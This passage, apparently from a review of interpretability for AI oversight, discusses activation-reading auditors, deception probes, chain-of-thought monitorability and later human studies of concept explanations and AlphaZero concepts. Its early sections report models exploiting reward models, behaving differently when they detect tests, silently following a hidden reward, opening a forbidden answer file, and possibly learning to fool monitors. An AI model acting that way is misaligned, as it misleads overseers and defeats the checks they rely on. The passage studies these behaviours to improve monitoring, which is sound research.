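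Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested automated auditors on a model whose behavior had a known root cause. Researchers had trained it to exploit the preferences of reward models, the networks that score answers during training. Auditors with the new texts found the root cause more often than the others did. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, they succeeded without access to the model's training data, whereas auditors with sparse autoencoders and auditors that could only talk to the model failed.

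The method requires too much compute for constant monitoring, because each activation vector takes hundreds of tokens to describe. At 300 tokens per vector, describing every vector from one layer for a 1,000-token conversation would take 300,000 tokens.

### Awareness of being tested

Amodei worried that models might behave well only during tests, and OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. Developers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses any awareness that the model doesn't write down.

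The texts from Claude's activations contained signs of awareness much more often than its written output did. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that the texts indicated awareness in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, and that the model never mentioned it on seven of those ten. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the texts indicated awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations with users.

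Texts made from ordinary use can also mistakenly mention testing. This happened in about 4% of cases in the controls for the 16 evaluations, so a rate of 5% or 6% on an evaluation is barely above the noise. The rate for the coding benchmark is well above it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check these readings against the model's actual beliefs, because those beliefs are not observable. Instead, they checked whether the readings changed when they should. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the measured awareness, and steering the model towards or away from awareness shifted the measurement in the expected direction.

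These checks make it likely that the texts reflect something in the activations that distinguishes tests from real use. They don't show that it affected the model's behaviour, since a model could recognise the format of a famous benchmark without acting on it. Steering the model away from the representation would test this. Nanda points to earlier Anthropic work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

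### Whether the text is true

The texts contain many false statements. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Such errors are easy to find by comparing the text with the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the error rate stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. They also found that the general theme was usually right when the details were wrong, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the texts for several neighbouring tokens. They therefore recommend reading for themes and treating any single claim with suspicion.

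This check covers only claims about the input. A claim such as "the model is planning to mislead the grader" cannot be checked against the input, and such claims could be false more or less often than claims about the input. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so, like a powerful probe, it may draw a conclusion from the activations that the original model never drew.

Editing the text is a better test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who grabs a carrot. The text for the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the rest of the text to match. They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, though the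 steering succeeded only about half the time. The vector could have had this effect just by making the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned.

A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a hidden instruction showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the texts. The researchers then edited the texts to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions at a single token of the instruction. This made the model give odd numbers much more often than steering with a random vector did. The edit only replaced "reward" with "penalty", so it could not have worked by promoting the words of the answer. In this small example, the texts described something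 that the model was using.

### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI monitors these chains of thought for reward hacking and other misbehaviour, and tries to avoid training that puts strong pressure on their content. This monitoring depends on models continuing to write down the reasoning that matters.

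*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as taking "very seriously the decrease in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability". GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the company's flagship model. If monitorability declines in the same way in later models, OpenAI expects to have much less confidence that its current systems can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. It is looking into alternatives, including monitors that use activations.

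The decline strengthens the case for reading activations, since a probe doesn't depend on what the model writes. But it doesn't make probes more accurate, and it may make good ones harder to build, because written reasoning is one way researchers identify deceptive sessions to label.

### Labels, new situations and the limits of reliability

To train a probe for deception, researchers need examples of a model misleading someone and examples of it being honest. A false statement doesn't by itself show deception, because the model may have been mistaken. Researchers can tell a model to lie, but a probe trained on the resulting statements may detect obedience or play-acting instead of deception. They can get labels they are sure of by training a model to misbehave on cue, as Anthropic did, but the result may not carry over to other models.

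One way to get reliable labels is to monitor behaviour that can be checked against records. Booth describes an experiment by Goodfire in which models solved mathematical puzzles with access to a file of answers they had been told not to open. After ordinary training, they opened it almost every time. Whether a model opened the file can be checked, so labelling this behaviour doesn't require a theory of what the model intended. This method works for known kinds of cheating, but not for misleading answers to questions whose correct answers nobody can look up.

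A second objection is that a probe may fail on inputs unlike its training examples. The linear probe for Gemini missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, so a developer who tested only short attacks would not have discovered the larger problem. Kramár and colleagues fixed it because they also tested long prompts. Some kinds of probe may generalise better than others. Rakuten, an internet company, uses probes to find personal data in its agents' traffic, and Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that probes built on sparse autoencoder features generalised from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. This differs from what the DeepMind team found for harmful intent, and Goodfire sells such tools, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

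Using a monitor's readings as a training target is also risky, because a model rewarded for readings that look harmless may learn to produce such readings without behaving better. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises this concern about texts made from activations.

Difficulties of this kind lead Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, to doubt that current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor systems far more intelligent than people. This is a much lower expectation than Amodei's aim of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Nanda argues that people often present interpretability as the only viable approach because they hold tests of behaviour to a standard that neither approach can meet. He still recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. In an interview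 with 80,000 Hours, he calls himself "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work.

A second monitor helps more if it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose a probe and a monitor of written reasoning each miss 20% of deceptive sessions. Together they miss only 4% if their failures are independent, but 20% if they miss the same sessions, in which case the second monitor adds only false alarms. The two use different evidence, which is a reason to expect some independence. But researchers have measured failures mostly on known attacks and on models with deliberate faults, and a model's most subtle deceptions might escape both monitors.

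A reader who replied to Nanda's post on the Alignment Forum questioned the sixth claim, that people can act on the result. The reader doubted that evidence from a model's internals could convince other people that the model was deceptive. A company would find it hard to cancel a release over a high reading on a direction whose meaning its own researchers dispute. Internal evidence is more persuasive when it leads to something others can check. For example, the texts about Russian led Anthropic's researchers to the faulty examples in the training data.

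## What people can learn from concept explanations, and concepts they lack

The sixth claim in the argument for alignment is that people can act on what they read in a model. This requires that people understand the explanation and judge the model better with it than without it. Researchers have tested this by giving people concept explanations and asking them to predict a model's answer, make a decision with the model's help, or notice a fault.

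### Predicting a model's answers

People who understand how a model works should be able to predict what it will do. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants read explanations of a text model's decisions and guessed its outputs. For beer reviews, they were right 98.3% of the time with explanations from the paper's own method, ECO-Concept, and 83.3% with explanations from ConceptSHAP. For news articles, the figures were 86.7% and 78.3%.

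Part of this success may come from explanations that reveal the model's prediction. If the explanation for a review lists "delicious", a reader will guess that the model rated the beer highly, without learning what it would predict for any other review.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a harder test. An observer sees the model's answer to one case, then predicts its answer to a similar case, once with the explanation of the first answer and once without it. The score is

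(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, it removes a quarter of the errors, so the score is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Mayne and colleagues used language models as observers and gave them explanations that models had written about their own answers. The scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, but in 5% to 15% of cases all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. People given concept explanations could take the same test.

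### Making decisions with a model's help

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people sorted pictures of sparrows into two species. Each person classified ten items, and different groups got different amounts of help from a concept bottleneck model with six concepts, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest".

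| Help from the model | Emails classified correctly | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of help were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from each other. With birds, only the two groups shown concepts did significantly better than people without help, and neither did significantly better than the group shown only the model's answers. The researchers had chosen the items so that the model was right on eight out of ten, so anyone who copied all its answers would have scored 80%. Even the best groups scored only three points higher.

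On emails the model got wrong, where oversight matters most, people who saw the concepts but could not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. This is encouraging, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the bird experiment had no significant difference of this kind.

People changed wrong concepts more often than right ones, but they changed only 22% of the wrong concepts for emails and 33% for birds. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, the group's score for birds rises to 86%, significantly higher than the answers-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues take this as a sign that people benefit from interacting with the model. However, excluding inactive people from only one group may also leave that group with more careful people. The researchers reply that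 the same exclusion made no difference for emails, but care may matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

Experts have not clearly gained from changing concepts either. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to tell melanomas from harmless growths in ten pictures. Those who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. With so few participants, the study could have detected only a very large difference. It also can't show whether the model helped, because nobody worked without it.

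The experts agreed with the model's original answer in 65.6% of the cases where they changed a concept and in 81.8% of the others. The model was right about 70% of these pictures, so Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts helped people trust it to the right degree. But the experts may have changed concepts because they already disagreed with the answer. A person can also agree with a model 70% of the time while accepting some of its wrong answers and rejecting some of its right ones.

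In a second experiment, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a bottleneck model. Concept explanations improved their play compared with advice alone (p = 0.042), but people who changed concepts did not play significantly better than those who didn't. In both experiments, people's changes often made the concepts more accurate without making the model's answer more accurate. Koh and colleagues had found large gains when they simulated corrections with recorded labels, but real users typically changed only two or three concepts, and these were often not the ones that affected the model's answer most.

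*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest gain among doctors. The system it tests names the features of a skin lesion that dermatologists use and marks where they appear. When 76 dermatologists saw only the system's diagnoses, their average accuracy on 16 pictures was 79.9%. When they also saw its explanations, their accuracy was 82.7% (p = 0.013). The gain is less than one extra correct diagnosis for every two doctors, and while 34 doctors improved, 20 got worse. The doctors had already seen the same pictures without the explanations, so some of the gain could come from having a second look.

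In *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) had sonographers estimate fetal age with help from a model that compares each scan with typical examples. He concludes that explanations can reduce both trust and performance when they don't match how users make the decision themselves.

### Noticing that a model relies on the wrong thing

Even when an explanation of a system is correct, an auditor still has to recognise the fault it reveals. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) tested whether people do this, using 59 participants and a simulated AI system that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each judgement was explained with five other pictures that the system supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, the system was apparently using the background, which has nothing to do with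 danger, whereas varied backgrounds meant it was ignoring them.

Participants rated how well the system did its job on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave higher ratings when the pictures matched the original in a relevant feature. The average rating was 60.1 when the person's distance from the tracks matched and 48.5 when it varied. The background made no significant difference, with averages of 55.0 when it matched and 53.6 when it varied. Only five people rated the system noticeably higher when the backgrounds varied, while 14 preferred matching ones. Yet an instruction video had warned everyone that the pictures could be too similar, and that the system might then fail on new ones.

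Müller and Klausing suspect that people ignored the background because they answered an easier question, whether each feature matters for danger. Asking directly what the system relied on might have produced better results. The participants were also not railway or AI experts, but the repeated background was much easier to spot than most real faults would be. Müller and Klausing cite earlier studies in which concept explanations did help people find faults, typically when the explanation isolated a single feature such as a watermark.

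### Human concepts in a chess program that never saw a human game

All these studies used concepts that people already had. A very capable model might also use concepts that no person has. Chess is a good place to look for them because DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned the game only by playing against itself, became stronger than any human player. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and its search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations.

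In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, first looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They took concepts from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player has both bishops. Because a program can compute these concepts, they could label positions from 100,000 games without human annotators.

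For each concept, the researchers trained linear probes at every layer of the network and at many stages of its training. A probe for a yes-or-no concept scores 0 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it is perfect, so an accuracy of 90% gives a score of 0.8. For other concepts, the score is the share of variance that the probe explains. They compared these scores with those of probes on the raw board and on an untrained network, to check that training had made the concepts easier to read.

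For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. They also typically rose over the first ten of the network's 20 blocks and then levelled off. In 12 positions, the probe's estimate of Stockfish's overall evaluation was far too favourable to White, and in all of them White could take Black's queen. The network seems to have already taken that capture into account.

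However, Stockfish's scores for threats and for material (the value of the pieces on the board) became harder to predict from AlphaZero's activations late in training. AlphaZero might have moved away from these concepts, or it might have developed better versions of them than Stockfish's formulas. As with any probing method, a high probe score does not establish that the network uses the concept.

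### Extracting concepts that human games lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has learned and people lack. Their earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes the four-step method in more detail.

The researchers kept positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in training, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. The difference probably reflects something AlphaZero learned late in training.

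**Finding directions.** In each position, AlphaZero's search prefers one sequence of moves and rejects others. The researchers assumed that a concept explains the preference. They looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute entries such that, at every step t,

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻,

where zₜ⁺ are the activations in the preferred sequence and zₜ⁻ those in a rejected one. Suppose the activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) in the preferred sequence, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) in the rejected one. The vector (1, 0) satisfies both conditions, since 3 > 1 and 4 > 2, and it needs only one unit. A vector of zeros would also satisfy them, so in practice something has to exclude it, such as a minimum gap between the two sides. If the plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Rejected sequences that branch off at several points add more conditions, which makes an accidental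 solution less likely.

**Testing whether a concept can be taught.** For each vector, the researchers collected positions that illustrate it. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. If a concept is useful, training on its positions should help the student more than the same training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

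To test for novelty, the researchers recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set. The novelty score is the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's, so errors of 0.5 and 0.3 would give a score of 0.2. They kept a vector only if its score was positive however many directions they used, which eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2% of the original vectors passed both tests.

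A positive score means that AlphaZero's games represent the vector better than human games do. Some people may still have the concept, since a grandmaster could understand an idea that rarely comes up in human play.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught the concepts to four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and finally tried to solve other positions of the same kind.

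In one example, White's pieces are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but say it is hard to label without oversimplifying.

All four players found AlphaZero's moves more often after the teaching than before, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them. This is the best evidence so far that people can learn something from a model's activations that nobody had put into words. But with only four players, the result could be luck. If each had an even chance of improving, all four would improve one time in 16. They may also have improved from warming up or getting used to AlphaZero's style.

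A full control group would have helped to rule this out. Other grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the student network did for comparison. Without such a group, the study is stronger evidence that strong players can learn from AlphaZero than that they learned these particular concepts. World champions are also unusually good at finding a pattern in a few examples, so the same method might not work for an ordinary auditor.

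### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters learned concepts without having names for them, but overseers need to discuss a model's concepts with each other and ask the model about them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that this will require new words. They assume that people and models divide up the world differently, so an existing word for a model's concept will often be misleading. They treat interpretability as a communication problem and propose words that both people and models can use. A good new word is general enough to be useful in many situations but specific enough to be precise.

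To teach a language model a new word, researchers add it to the vocabulary and give it its own vector, like every other word. Training adjusts only this vector, until prompts that contain the word produce the desired kind of answer. In their experiments, one new word controlled the length of answers and another made repeated answers more varied.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues trained new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the model what each word meant. To check a definition, they put it in a prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. Some definitions contained "machine-only synonyms", their term for words that seem unrelated to the concept to a human reader but affect the model in a similar way.

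These experiments show that a single vector can work as a word, but they teach the model length and flattery, which are concepts people already have. An overseer would need to learn one of the model's own concepts. The new word also has the same weakness as a CAV, because it can stand for anything the training examples have in common. A more direct test would train a word on examples selected by a model's own activations, like the chess positions, and check whether different people learn to apply it to the same new cases.

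### Whether capable models will share human concepts

The opposing view is that we will rarely need new words, because good concepts describe real patterns and any system that predicts the world well will find them. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues argue that as models improve, they represent things in increasingly similar ways, even when one is trained on pictures and another on text. But people took the pictures and wrote the text, so the models may have picked up human concepts from the data. McGrath and colleagues make the same point about earlier findings in image and language models.

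AlphaZero is stronger evidence for shared concepts because it learned without human games. But people invented chess, and some of the concepts, such as being in check, follow directly from the rules. Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero often combines familiar concepts in ways that break with traditional principles. This suggests that people may already have most of the concepts involved and lack only the combinations, so the results on new concepts conflict less with the idea of shared concepts than they seem to.

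A larger version of the chess study could help settle whether existing words can convey AlphaZero's concepts. One group of strong players would study examples of a new concept, a second would read the best available description in ordinary chess terms, and a third would study random AlphaZero positions. All three would then predict AlphaZero's moves in new positions. If the description worked as well as the examples, existing words would be enough for that concept. If only the examples worked, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would be right that people can learn the concept but have no words for it.

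Researchers could also train a series of increasingly strong systems without human data, in several fields, and measure how much of their behaviour known concepts explain. If that share grew as the systems became stronger, it would support the view that capable systems converge on human concepts. A shrinking share would suggest that people need new concepts to understand them, provided the list of known concepts was good enough to begin with.
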